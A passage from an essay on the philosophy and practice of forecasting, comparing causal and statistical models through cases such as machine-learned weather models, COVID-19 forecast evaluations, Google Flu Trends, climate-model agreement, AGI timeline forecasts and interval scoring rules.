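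According to Shmueli, leaving out a true cause tends to help when the data are noisy, the cause has a small effect, the sample is small or the cause has hardly varied in it, or the cause is closely correlated with something already in the model. Leaving out a correlated cause carries a risk that the formula leaves out, because it assumes that new observations arise in the same way as the old ones. For example, a model might forecast hospital admissions from positive tests and ignore the number of infections, because the two rise and fall together. If the government then stops paying for tests, they will stop moving together.

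It also follows that a more accurate model need not be a truer one. This is a problem for Northcott, who treats successful prediction as the best evidence that a model captures real causes.

### Weather models without equations of motion

When Northcott wrote about weather forecasting, forecasters computed almost everything from physical laws. Some models now learn from past weather instead. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, computes the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step until it reaches ten days. In its developers' tests, GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast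 is for). GenCast followed in 2024. It produces a set of possible forecasts, and its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based runs on 97% of 1,320 such combinations. ECMWF has run its own machine-learned model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025.

Newer machine-learned models have widened the gap. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of near-ground temperature over land for all of 2022. Under a proper scoring rule, the average penalty for forecasts three days ahead was 17% lower for the operational version of GenCast than for ECMWF's physics-based set, and 25% lower for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, lowered the physics-based set's penalty by 14%, so a large part of the machine-learned models'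 advantage may come from avoiding regular errors that the physics-based model makes near the ground.

These results are strong evidence that a forecaster can forecast very well without representing the causes. But the machine-learned models still depend on models that do represent them. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, and most machine-learned models start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system helped to produce.

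### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model's average accuracy over a year of weather is a poor guide to how well it forecasts events unlike any in its training data. To create such events, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all the moments with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, a machine-learned weather model. These made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained a control version with a quarter of the data removed at random but the strong storms kept. They then used both versions, and one trained on all the data, to forecast the 20 storms that reached Category 5 between 2018 and 2023.

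The control version did about as well as the one trained on all the data. The version trained without strong storms did badly at forecasting them. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 showed a moderate Category 3 storm, while nearly all the forecasts from the other two versions reached Category 5. Yet it was as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of storms, so someone who checked only its average accuracy would have had no warning of this failure.

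Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts less. A version trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. It could apparently apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The many deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics in the training data did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in causes: tropical storms draw their energy from the heat that moist air releases as it rises and condenses, while the others draw theirs mainly from temperature differences between air masses. A meteorologist who knows this can tell which past storms are useful for forecasting a new one.

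However, the version with all the data forecast the strength of the storms fairly well even though it broke a basic physical rule. In real storms, wind speeds match the differences in pressure, but in its forecasts they didn't within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre. The experiment therefore shows that this model couldn't extrapolate to a new kind of event, but not that forecasts have to be physically consistent to be accurate.

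### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues compared versions of one machine-learned model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three such models, including GraphCast, with HRES. They defined a record as a value beyond anything observed at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records set in 2020. A large heatwave counted once for each place and time at which it broke a record.

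Across all weather in 2020, most of the machine-learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES. For record temperatures alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The machine-learned models usually underestimated the heat, and their errors grew as the temperature rose further above the old record. Zhang and colleagues think HRES did better on records because physical laws still hold in unprecedented conditions, whereas a machine-learned model essentially interpolates between past observations.

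Scoring only the occasions when a record occurred ignores false alarms. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would never miss a record and would not be penalised for the days she was wrong. Zhang and colleagues knew this and reported other checks, which also favoured HRES. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study, then joined a second team to study the problem further. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three machine-learned models in 2022 and counted both missed records and false alarms. The table shows their results for heat records.

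| Model | Share of actual records it missed | Share of its forecast records that did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as there were, while the machine-learned models forecast far too few. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the actual records, HRES generally came out best. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, and penalises them up to three times as heavily as comparable misses, the machine-learned models were clearly ahead at longer lead times. All the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and differed mainly in calibration. Some of the same researchers had already corrected for calibration in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme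 Events* (2026), and found that the machine-learned models were potentially more accurate on records.

The right score depends on who is using the forecast. A city that opens cooling centres during heatwaves can tolerate some false alarms, because missing a deadly heatwave is much worse. For that city, HRES may well be the best of these four.

Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair and that forecasts that give probabilities should be compared instead. Developers usually train a model like GraphCast to minimize its squared errors, which it does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 34°C, the average is 35.8°C, which may be well below the record even though a record is quite possible. HRES instead computes one way the weather could develop, so it might forecast 40°C or 34°C.

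The machine-learned models did better on that comparison. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of the physics-based set, GenCast's was 21% better, and that of the statistically corrected physics-based forecasts was 14% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the corrected physics-based forecasts.

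But it is hard to say which records were set. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022, and the ECMWF analysis that Wessel and colleagues used as their main standard contains 795,818. Only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the machine-learned models no longer had a consistent advantage. They also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where the machine-learned models' scores for records were 7% to 19% better.

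The experiment on tropical storms was a more severe test, which may explain why its results were different. A July temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a machine-learned model may have had plenty of similar weather to learn from. The version of FourCastNet that failed was trained without strong tropical storms from anywhere in the world. If this explanation is right, a machine-learned model needs to have learned from similar events somewhere, though not necessarily in the place it is forecasting. Nobody has shown this for heat. Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and they say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation.

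### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Weather forecasters have decades of data and get new results every few hours. In the spring of 2020, epidemiologists had only a few weeks of unreliable data on a new virus. One might expect a causal model to help most in that situation.

The CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub that April to collect forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 it had more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any method. Some built mechanistic models, which represent how infection spreads, and others extended patterns in the data. Each week the Hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble.

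Evaluators compared all of these with a naive baseline. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes the baseline used in a similar European project. That baseline forecasts that the latest weekly figure will continue, with a range based on how much the figure has changed from week to week. Making this forecast requires no knowledge of viruses.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, examined 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths. About two-thirds were more accurate than the baseline, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, found that most of the 22 models they assessed did worse than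 a naive baseline in 2021, and that the models' ranges were often too narrow. The two teams covered different periods and scored the forecasts differently, but in both studies, modelling the epidemic did not guarantee a more accurate forecast than "the same as last week".

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were least reliable when waves were growing, which was when people needed them most. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time during the growth of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Mechanistic modellers did not know in advance how fast a new variant would spread or how people would react to it.

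The Hub's records aren't enough to tell whether mechanistic models did better than statistical ones, because the teams also differed in skill, data and effort. Some statistical modellers used causal information such as how much people were travelling, and mechanistic modellers kept refitting their models to the latest figures. A simulation removes some of these differences. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tested 14 mechanistic and statistical models on artificial epidemics, generated by a program that follows individual people as they infect one another. The models forecast hospitalisations one and two weeks ahead, and every model was the best at some point and the worst at another.

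In these simulations, the disease did spread from person to person, so the mechanistic modellers had the right general idea about the causes. Shmueli's argument suggests why that wasn't enough; they still had to estimate the rate of spread from a short and noisy record. Over one or two weeks, the existing trend also contains much of the useful information, because many of the people who will soon need a hospital bed are already infected.

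A mechanistic model should have more of an advantage over several months, as immunity builds up and changes the trend. The Hub offers little evidence of this. By then, the outcome also depends on new variants and on what governments and the public decide to do, which a model of transmission does not forecast.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the standard example of a correlation that stopped holding. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with official records of visits to doctors for flu-like illness, and kept the few dozen that fitted best. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures held back for testing. The model met the usual standard of the accuracy view, and Google launched it in 2008.

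The following spring a new strain of flu, H1N1, arrived outside the normal season, and the model largely missed its first wave. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the model had partly been detecting winter instead of flu. This did not matter in most years, because flu and many unrelated searches both become more common in the cold months. Google revised the model, but its estimates were then too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had contributed, for instance by suggesting health-related searches to people who had not been thinking of flu.

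*Limits to prediction* (Narayanan and Salganik, 2020) calls this kind of change drift, meaning that the relation between a model's inputs and what it predicts shifts over time. It gives the example of flu models built on pre-2020 data, which may need adjusting because COVID-19 changed how people respond to epidemics. Only a few phenomena, such as the explosion of stars, do not drift on a human timescale.

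Thinking about why people search for flu could have warned Google's engineers that their estimates might fail, but it would not have given them a better forecast. Lazer and colleagues got more accurate estimates than Google's by projecting forward three-week-old official figures, without any theory of flu or of why people search for it. Google's failure is therefore a weak argument for replacing statistical models with causal ones.

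### Knowing how, but not whether or when

A scientist may understand how something could happen without being able to forecast whether it will. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a similar gap in AI systems. Their test, CUSP, turns 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into four kinds of questions: whether researchers would achieve a result by a given date, which of four approaches would work, how researchers might achieve the result, and when it would appear. They put the questions to six language models and looked mainly at advances that came after each model's training data ended.

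Of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was best at choosing the approach. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When predicting whether an advance would happen, it was right 49% of the time, and none of the six did better than 53%. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. All six tended to predict dates that were too late, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months on average. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, their proposals were often feasible but seldom resembled what scientists later did.

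One question concerned a new type of compound that might strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by December 2025, partly on the grounds that such a specific finding is unlikely to appear by any given date. It predicted November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025.

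GPT-5.4's reason was sensible, since most narrow findings that someone could describe in advance will not appear on schedule. But Wu and colleagues wrote their questions from findings that did appear, together with altered versions that did not, so "yes" was correct far more often than it would be for a random idea in a laboratory. GPT-5.4 also did no better than chance at judging whether advances had occurred when they came before the end of its training data, so its low score does not only reflect a failure to predict the future. It may also have trouble telling a real finding from a slightly altered one.

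The contrast between the two kinds of question is the most useful result for the explanatory view. Answering a multiple-choice question means identifying how an advance will happen, given that it will. Knowing how a drug acts on a cell helps with that. Whether a team publishes the result by December depends on other causes, such as who is working on it, how much money they have and whether the experiment goes well the first time. In Broadbent's terms, the models could often identify how an advance would happen, but not why it would happen by a given date rather than later or never.

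In CUSP, letting the models search for information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts, but the forecasts remained poor. CUSP's results are a reason not to trust forecasters of scientific progress merely because they understand the science. The results do not show that explanations are useless for forecasting, because Wu and colleagues did not compare forecasters who had an explanation of scientific progress with forecasters who lacked one.

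### The conditions under which causes help

The evidence most favours causal knowledge when somebody intends to intervene, but it comes mainly from cases like the Lucas critique, not from contests between models. The weather and Hub comparisons could not have shown how well a model predicts the effect of a new policy, because nobody changes the weather in response to a forecast and the Hub's teams mostly forecast what would happen under whatever policies were adopted.

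When conditions change for some other reason, knowing the causes has helped forecasters more in recognizing that a forecast might fail than in replacing it. People could have worked out why Google's correlation was fragile, but the biology of the virus was not enough to predict how Americans would behave during the Omicron wave. A causal model adapts well only if the forecaster also knows how the causes are changing.

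The case for using physics to forecast unprecedented extremes looked stronger in April 2026 than it did by October. The storm experiment is still the clearest evidence of danger, but it involves only one fairly old machine-learned model and 20 storms. None of the studies described here includes a comparable test for floods or droughts, and Wessel and colleagues expect that such rare events may provide too few cases for reliable statistics.

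Over ten days, longer lead times favour the machine-learned weather models. Over decades, the best evidence for causal models is the record of global warming projections. By about 1970, the world's average temperature had been roughly flat for 30 years, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted little change. Climate modellers predicted warming because they understood the effect of carbon dioxide. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what happened, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers adjusted for modellers' wrong assumptions about future greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. That record is impressive, but all 17 projections concern the same planet and the same rise in temperature, and the physics of the global average is unusually well understood.

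Very few studies have had equally skilled teams forecast the same outcomes from the same data, some with a causal model and some without. Until there are more, a forecaster with many recent and similar cases has good reason to use whichever model has been most accurate, and to use what is known about the causes to decide whether the next case is still similar.

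## When does agreement between models count as evidence?

Forecasters who have no long record on similar questions often point out that several models give the same answer. This is sometimes a good reason to trust the answer, but models can also agree because they share a mistake. In 2020, IHME and Harvard both overestimated the need for hospital beds because both used misleading early data. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to tell whether agreement between models is evidence that they are right.

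### Levins and the truth among false models

The population biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no manageable model of an ecosystem can be general, realistic and precise at once, so every usable model contains falsehoods. He proposed studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a central biological assumption. If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

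Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement guarantees truth only if at least one of the models is true. Levins had assumed that all of them were false, and false models can agree on a false result. If nobody knows whether the set includes a true model, it is unclear why agreement should count as evidence. The models may agree because of something they share rather than anything in nature. Orzack and Sober also worried that biologists would compare models with one another instead of testing them against data.

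Levins replied that the shared assumption needs its own evidence, and that comparing models shows whether the result comes from that assumption or from the simplifications. In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg developed a similar idea in more detail. On his account, modellers look for a result that several models share and then for the causal structure that produces it. They conclude that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. Agreement between models supports this conditional claim, but only observation can show that a real ecosystem has the structure.

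Weisberg's main example comes from Vito Volterra, who wanted to know why predators had made up a larger share of the fish caught in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. In Volterra's model, the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P) change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP,

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, *a* is how readily predators catch prey, and *b* is how efficiently they turn prey into new predators. Over a full cycle, the average numbers are m/(ab) prey and r/a predators, so there are rb/m predators for each prey fish. Fishing kills both, which lowers *r* and raises *m*. If *r* is 1, *m* is 0.5 and fishing removes both kinds at a rate of 0.2, the ratio falls from 2b to 0.8b/0.7, or about 1.14b. Less fishing has the opposite effect, as in the Adriatic.

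The model is crude, since its prey would multiply forever without predators. But models that limit the prey's growth also imply that fishing favours prey over predators. A biologist can therefore expect this effect wherever predators and prey control each other's numbers in the way the models assume, but has to study the fish to find out whether they do. The models' agreement on the direction of the effect is weak evidence of its size.

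### Parker's analysis of climate ensembles

Climate scientists usually want to know what will happen, such as how much a region will warm, and not only what would follow if a certain structure were present. In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examined whether agreement between models can support such forecasts. She considered whether agreement might show that a hypothesis is likely to be true, justify more confidence in it, or make a claim to have evidence for it more secure.

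Agreement shows that a hypothesis is likely to be true if at least one model in the ensemble is likely to be right about it. This is a probabilistic version of the case in which Orzack and Sober accepted agreement as proof. A good record could justify the assumption, such as at least one model having been right in 95 of the last 100 similar forecasts. Weather forecasters can compile such a record, but climate scientists can't for projections that run for decades. In addition, no one designed the usual ensembles to cover all the possibilities.

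Agreement between models should substantially increase confidence in a hypothesis if the models are much more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Parker doubts that scientists can assume this, because today's models leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way. When one model is wrong about something, another is therefore more likely to be wrong about it too.

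A claim to have evidence is more secure if it would still hold were one of its assumptions false, for example because a second model gives the same result without that assumption. But climate models share many assumptions, partly because their builders face the same limits of computing power and scientific knowledge.

Parker concludes that none of the three arguments works for today's climate models. She limits this conclusion to hypotheses that scientists want to investigate and don't already consider very likely or very unlikely, which excludes the hypothesis that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker considers that hypothesis well supported because it holds across many models and methods of analysis and other kinds of evidence also support it. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd gives agreement between climate models more weight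 as evidence, but she too defends it mainly for core claims such as this one.

### The effective number of models

A simple formula shows how much shared error matters. Suppose that each of *n* models has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of the models' average then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the models were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The average of the correlated models is therefore as accurate as the average of

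n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of models.

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Twenty models whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.9 independent models. Adding another 80 hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. In this example, the limit is 2.

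Shared error also makes the models look more trustworthy than they are. Suppose each of the twenty models is typically wrong by 1°C, and their average by 0.72°C. The shared part of the error moves all the models in the same direction, so they differ from one another less than they differ from the truth. An analyst who saw only their spread and assumed they were independent would calculate a typical error of 0.16°C for the average, less than a quarter of its actual typical error.

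By 2020, 35 modelling groups had submitted 89 versions of climate models to the main international comparison project. The effective number of independent models was smaller than 89, because groups often share assumptions and algorithms, but it is hard to say how much smaller. Errors are more strongly correlated in some pairs of models than in others, and scientists can measure these correlations only for quantities they have already observed, which may differ from the correlations for the climate of 2100.

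### Can related models still provide evidence?

Corey Dethier thinks philosophers have made too much of independence. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that even closely related models can provide strong evidence when the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether climate sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5°C. For a hypothesis *h*, the combined evidence from the models is

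P(evidence | h) / P(evidence | not h) = S × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each *r* is the likelihood ratio for one model alone, and *S* is a correction for how the models are related. If they are independent, *S* is 1. If a shared error would explain their agreement better than the truth of *h* would, *S* is less than 1.

In Dethier's example, each of ten models is only 1.5 times as likely to support *h* if *h* is true as if it is false, and *S* is one-fifth. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1.5¹⁰/5, or about 12, which raises an initial 50% probability for *h* to about 92%.

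Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic if anything, but a correction of one-fifth may be too generous. If the ten models were exact copies, they would provide no more evidence than one of them, so the combined ratio would be 1.5 and *S* would be about 1/38. The 50% would rise only to 60%. Real climate models are somewhere between exact copies and independent models, and the argument depends on how independent they are.

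Dethier's better evidence is a finding by Reto Knutti and colleagues that climate models tend to disagree with one another where they are wrong. If models agreed mainly because they shared mistakes, we would expect them to agree in those places. The finding is a good reason to give agreement some weight, though it comes from quantities scientists can already check.

Even Dethier does not think scientists can use agreement to decide which *range* to believe. If every model gives a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, then every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, so their agreement is no reason to prefer the narrower range. Scientists have to look at how the results are distributed, or at how large the models' errors are likely to be. The physicist Jean Perrin understood the different experiments for measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance)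 well enough to set limits on their errors, so he could look for the one range that was within the limits of all of them. Climate scientists don't understand their models' errors nearly as well.

Erica Thompson, who studies how people use models, suggests that modellers try to build a plausible model that gives a different answer, instead of adding more models like those they have. She told David Roberts, in *On the abuse (and proper use) of climate models*, that people want to know whether any such model is possible. As a doctoral student, she had found that climate models disagreed about whether North Atlantic storms would move north or south and whether they would become stronger or weaker. Often even the models' stated ranges didn't overlap. Her suggestion is close to Broadbent's test, which is to consider how a prediction could most easily be wrong. It has a similar weakness, since someone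 has to decide which models are plausible.

### The hawkmoth effect

Running a model many times with slight variations, as ECMWF does, helps forecasters allow for the butterfly effect, the growth of small starting errors in a chaotic system. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues argued in 2014 that the resulting probabilities can still be badly wrong if the model's structure is slightly wrong. Thompson named this problem the "hawkmoth effect".

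Their example is a population of fish in a pond. Let *x* be the population as a share of the largest possible one. The model gives the next value as

4x(1 − x),

but the true rule is

0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × 3.2x(1 − 2x² + x³).

Over a single step from the same starting population, the model's forecast and the true value never differ by more than about 0.005. But from a fish population of exactly 0.3, the model forecasts 0.84 after one step, 0.45 after eight and 0.04 after ten, while the true values are 0.84, 0.35 and 0.35. Starting the model from many points near 0.3 gives a distribution of forecasts, which also drifts away from the true distribution. Frigg and colleagues imagine someone who offers bets on the fish population at odds based on the model's probabilities, and show that this person can soon go bankrupt.

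Frigg and colleagues apply the argument to local climate projections for Britain. A set published in 2009 gave probabilities for squares 25 kilometres wide, including a 50% chance that average summer rainfall in central London would be 20–30% lower by 2080 under a medium emissions scenario. They doubt that anyone should base plans on such precise figures, because the climate system is nonlinear and every climate model has some structural error.

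Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that this overstates the danger. They argued that a fish population that follows a chaotic equation is a poor guide to a climate model, and that the example doesn't show how fast errors grow in the quantities planners care about. In a second reply in 2019, Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas argued that the mathematical results behind the hawkmoth effect show only that *some* small changes to a model's equations alter its behaviour, not that most do. In a chaotic system, by contrast, almost any small change in the starting point leads to a very different path.

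The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated the effect in climate models. Weather forecasting also shows that an imperfect model of a chaotic system can give useful probabilities, at least for a week or two. But anyone who forecasts rainfall for 2080 still needs a reason to think their model's errors don't matter, and the lack of proof that they matter isn't one.

If small errors in a model's form often ruined its forecasts, models with different errors should usually disagree. Agreement between them is some evidence that the result is not sensitive to their differences, but it is no evidence about errors they all share.

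### The climate models that ran too hot

The IPCC faced a practical version of these problems in its sixth assessment report, published in 2021. In earlier reports, it had based its projections of global temperature largely on the average and spread of the available models, treating each model roughly equally. But many of the newest models were much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than older ones. In 10 of 55, climate sensitivity was above 5°C. The main reason was how the models represented clouds. In some, warming thinned or reduced low clouds, which then reflected less sunlight, causing further warming.

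The IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from several lines of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. It also considered how models' ability to reproduce observations relates to the amount of warming they project. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and it judged the chance of a value outside 2 to 5°C to be at most 10%. Simply counting models would have put the chance of a value above 5°C at about 18%. To project future temperatures, the IPCC combined its estimate with model results adjusted for how well the models had reproduced recent warming, which several of the hot models had overestimated.

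These lines of evidence can go wrong for different reasons. Estimates from recent warming depend on how much air pollution has cooled the Earth, while estimates from the last ice age depend on how well scientists can reconstruct temperatures from natural records. A mistake about clouds in a set of new models would not affect the thermometer readings. The lines are not completely independent, since scientists also use models to interpret past climates. But agreement between them is much better evidence than agreement between twenty models that treat clouds the same way.

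Scientists could still use the hot models to study what the world would look like at 2°C or 3°C of warming, whenever it reached that level. They could also use the models to investigate whether a dangerously high climate sensitivity, though unlikely, was possible.

### Do different methods agree about AGI?

Forecasters also cite agreement as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In a report for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts from expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power. All three kinds of forecast have moved towards earlier dates. They write that the consistency of the shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but add that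 all the methods have significant limitations.

| Method | What it forecasts | Earlier median or central estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | AGI by the platform's own, easier criteria | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
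| Models based on computing power | When enough computing power will be available for advanced AI | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (with newer data) |

Survey researchers ask people who build AI for their opinions, Metaculus combines the estimates of anyone who takes part, and the modellers calculate a date from trends in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency. A programming mistake in a model would not directly change the survey's results.

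Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models base their AGI forecasts on mostly the same information. According to Sarma and colleagues, survey experts may revise their views after events such as the release of GPT-3, forecasting platforms often move quickly after major model releases, and analysts updated the computing models because algorithms and computing power had improved faster than expected. All of these are responses to the same rapid progress. That progress may be an excellent reason to expect AGI sooner, but it should count as one piece of evidence even if all three kinds of forecast reflect it.

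The forecasters also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues say that the computing models have shaped expectations in research, industry and government, where survey respondents and many platform users work. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". This warning weakens their description of the methods as independent, but they don't estimate the overlap. If the errors of the three methods correlated at 0.5, the methods would be equivalent to 1.5 independent ones under the formula above, and at 0.8 to about 1.15.

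Definitions cause a different problem. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, though the two sound similar. The three methods in the table forecast different things, so they can't confirm one another's dates, but they can agree about the direction of change. "AGI will arrive sooner than most forecasters expected in 2020" is the kind of yes-or-no claim that Dethier thinks agreement can support. But the methods don't agree that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, because the survey's median date is 2047.

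Researchers could find out how independent the methods are. They could ask survey respondents which forecasts they had read, and compare the answers of those who had read the computing models or looked at Metaculus with the answers of those who hadn't. They could also collect estimates before respondents saw anyone else's.

A stronger test would use forecasts that resolve within a year or two, such as scores on a new benchmark or the length of task AI systems can complete. If surveys, platforms and models all missed these results in the same direction and by similar amounts, their errors would be highly correlated, and their agreement would deserve less weight than if they had missed in different directions. Even if they missed in different directions, their errors might be more correlated for AGI, since all three could rest on the same wrong assumption that progress on measurable tasks leads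 to general ability.

Following Thompson's approach, forecasters would look for a plausible model that still gives a late date, perhaps one in which AI systems keep improving at easily tested tasks but not at long, poorly defined work. They could then work out what that model implies for the next few years and check whether it happens. Until someone does this, the shift to earlier dates is best treated as little more than one line of evidence, most of it the recent progress of AI.

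## Can ranges, rare events and distant forecasts be scored?

Judging forecasters by their record requires a way to score each kind of forecast they make. The Brier and logarithmic scores work for a single probability of an event that soon either happens or doesn't. But people also want to check ranges, very small probabilities and claims about the year 2100. Some of these are easy to score, and some may be impossible.

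### Ranges for a quantity

Suppose a hospital asks for a range with a 90% chance of containing next week's admissions. Counting how often the range contains the outcome is a poor test, because a forecaster can be right exactly 90% of the time by giving a range of zero to a billion nine weeks out of ten and a range of only negative numbers in the tenth.

The usual remedy is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss alongside the rules for single probabilities. Write *l* and *u* for the ends of the range, *x* for the outcome, and α for the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range (0.1 for a 90% range). The penalty is

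- (u − l) if x falls inside the range,
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x falls below l,
- (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x falls above u.

Every forecast is therefore penalized for the width of its range, and a miss adds a further penalty in proportion to its size. For a 90% range, 2/α is 20, so the penalty grows by 20 points for each admission by which the outcome falls outside the range. The table compares a narrow range of 280 to 320 admissions with a wide one of 200 to 500.

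| Admissions | Penalty for 280–320 | Penalty for 200–500 |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | 40 | 300 |
| 330 | 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 | 300 |
| 350 | 40 + 20 × 30 = 640 | 300 |

The narrow range still scores better if it misses slightly. The two penalties are equal at 333 admissions, and above that the wide range scores better.

The score is proper. If a forecaster raises the upper end by one admission, she adds 1 to her penalty for certain and takes 20 off it whenever the outcome is higher. This lowers her expected penalty as long as she thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 20. Her best upper end is therefore the figure she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

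A single range gives only two points on a forecaster's probability distribution, so evaluators often ask for several ranges. Cramer and colleagues combined interval scores at many levels when they ranked the COVID-19 models. The penalty in an interval score is in the same units as the forecast, so a forecaster for a large state will have larger penalties than an equally good one for a small state.

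### Ranges of probabilities

The interval score compares a range with an observed value, so it can be used on a forecast range for sea-level rise once the rise has been measured. But it can't be used when a forecaster says that the chance of a flood is between 2% and 20%, because we can observe only whether the town floods, not the chance itself.

The obvious fixes don't work. If the town applies the Brier score to whichever end of the range turns out better, a forecaster can say "0% to 100%" every time and always get a penalty of zero. If it uses the worse end, the range of 2% to 20% gets a penalty of 0.96 after a flood and 0.04 otherwise. A forecaster who said 10% would get 0.81 or 0.01, so she does better whatever happens, and nobody has a reason to report a range.

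A scoring rule is *strictly* proper if only the honest report has the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011; full version 2012) showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

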